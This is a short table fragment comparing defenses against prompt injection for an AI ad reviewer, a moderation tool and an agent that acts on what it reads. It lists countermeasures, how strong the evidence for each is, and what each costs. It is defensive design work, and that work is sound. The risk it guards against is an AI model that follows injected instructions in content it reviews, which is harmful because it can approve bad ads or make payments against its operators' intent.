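| AI ad reviewer | Separate checks on text and screenshot, escalation of injection attempts, random sampling of approvals | Weak; no published test on a deployed platform | Staff time and delays for honest advertisers |
| Moderation tool | The same, without blaming owners for visitors' text | Weak; tests show that a single model is unreliable | Staff time and appeals |
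| Agent that acts on what it reads | CaMeL-style limits, with enforced approval for payments | Strongest, but only for actions | Some tasks fail or need a person |
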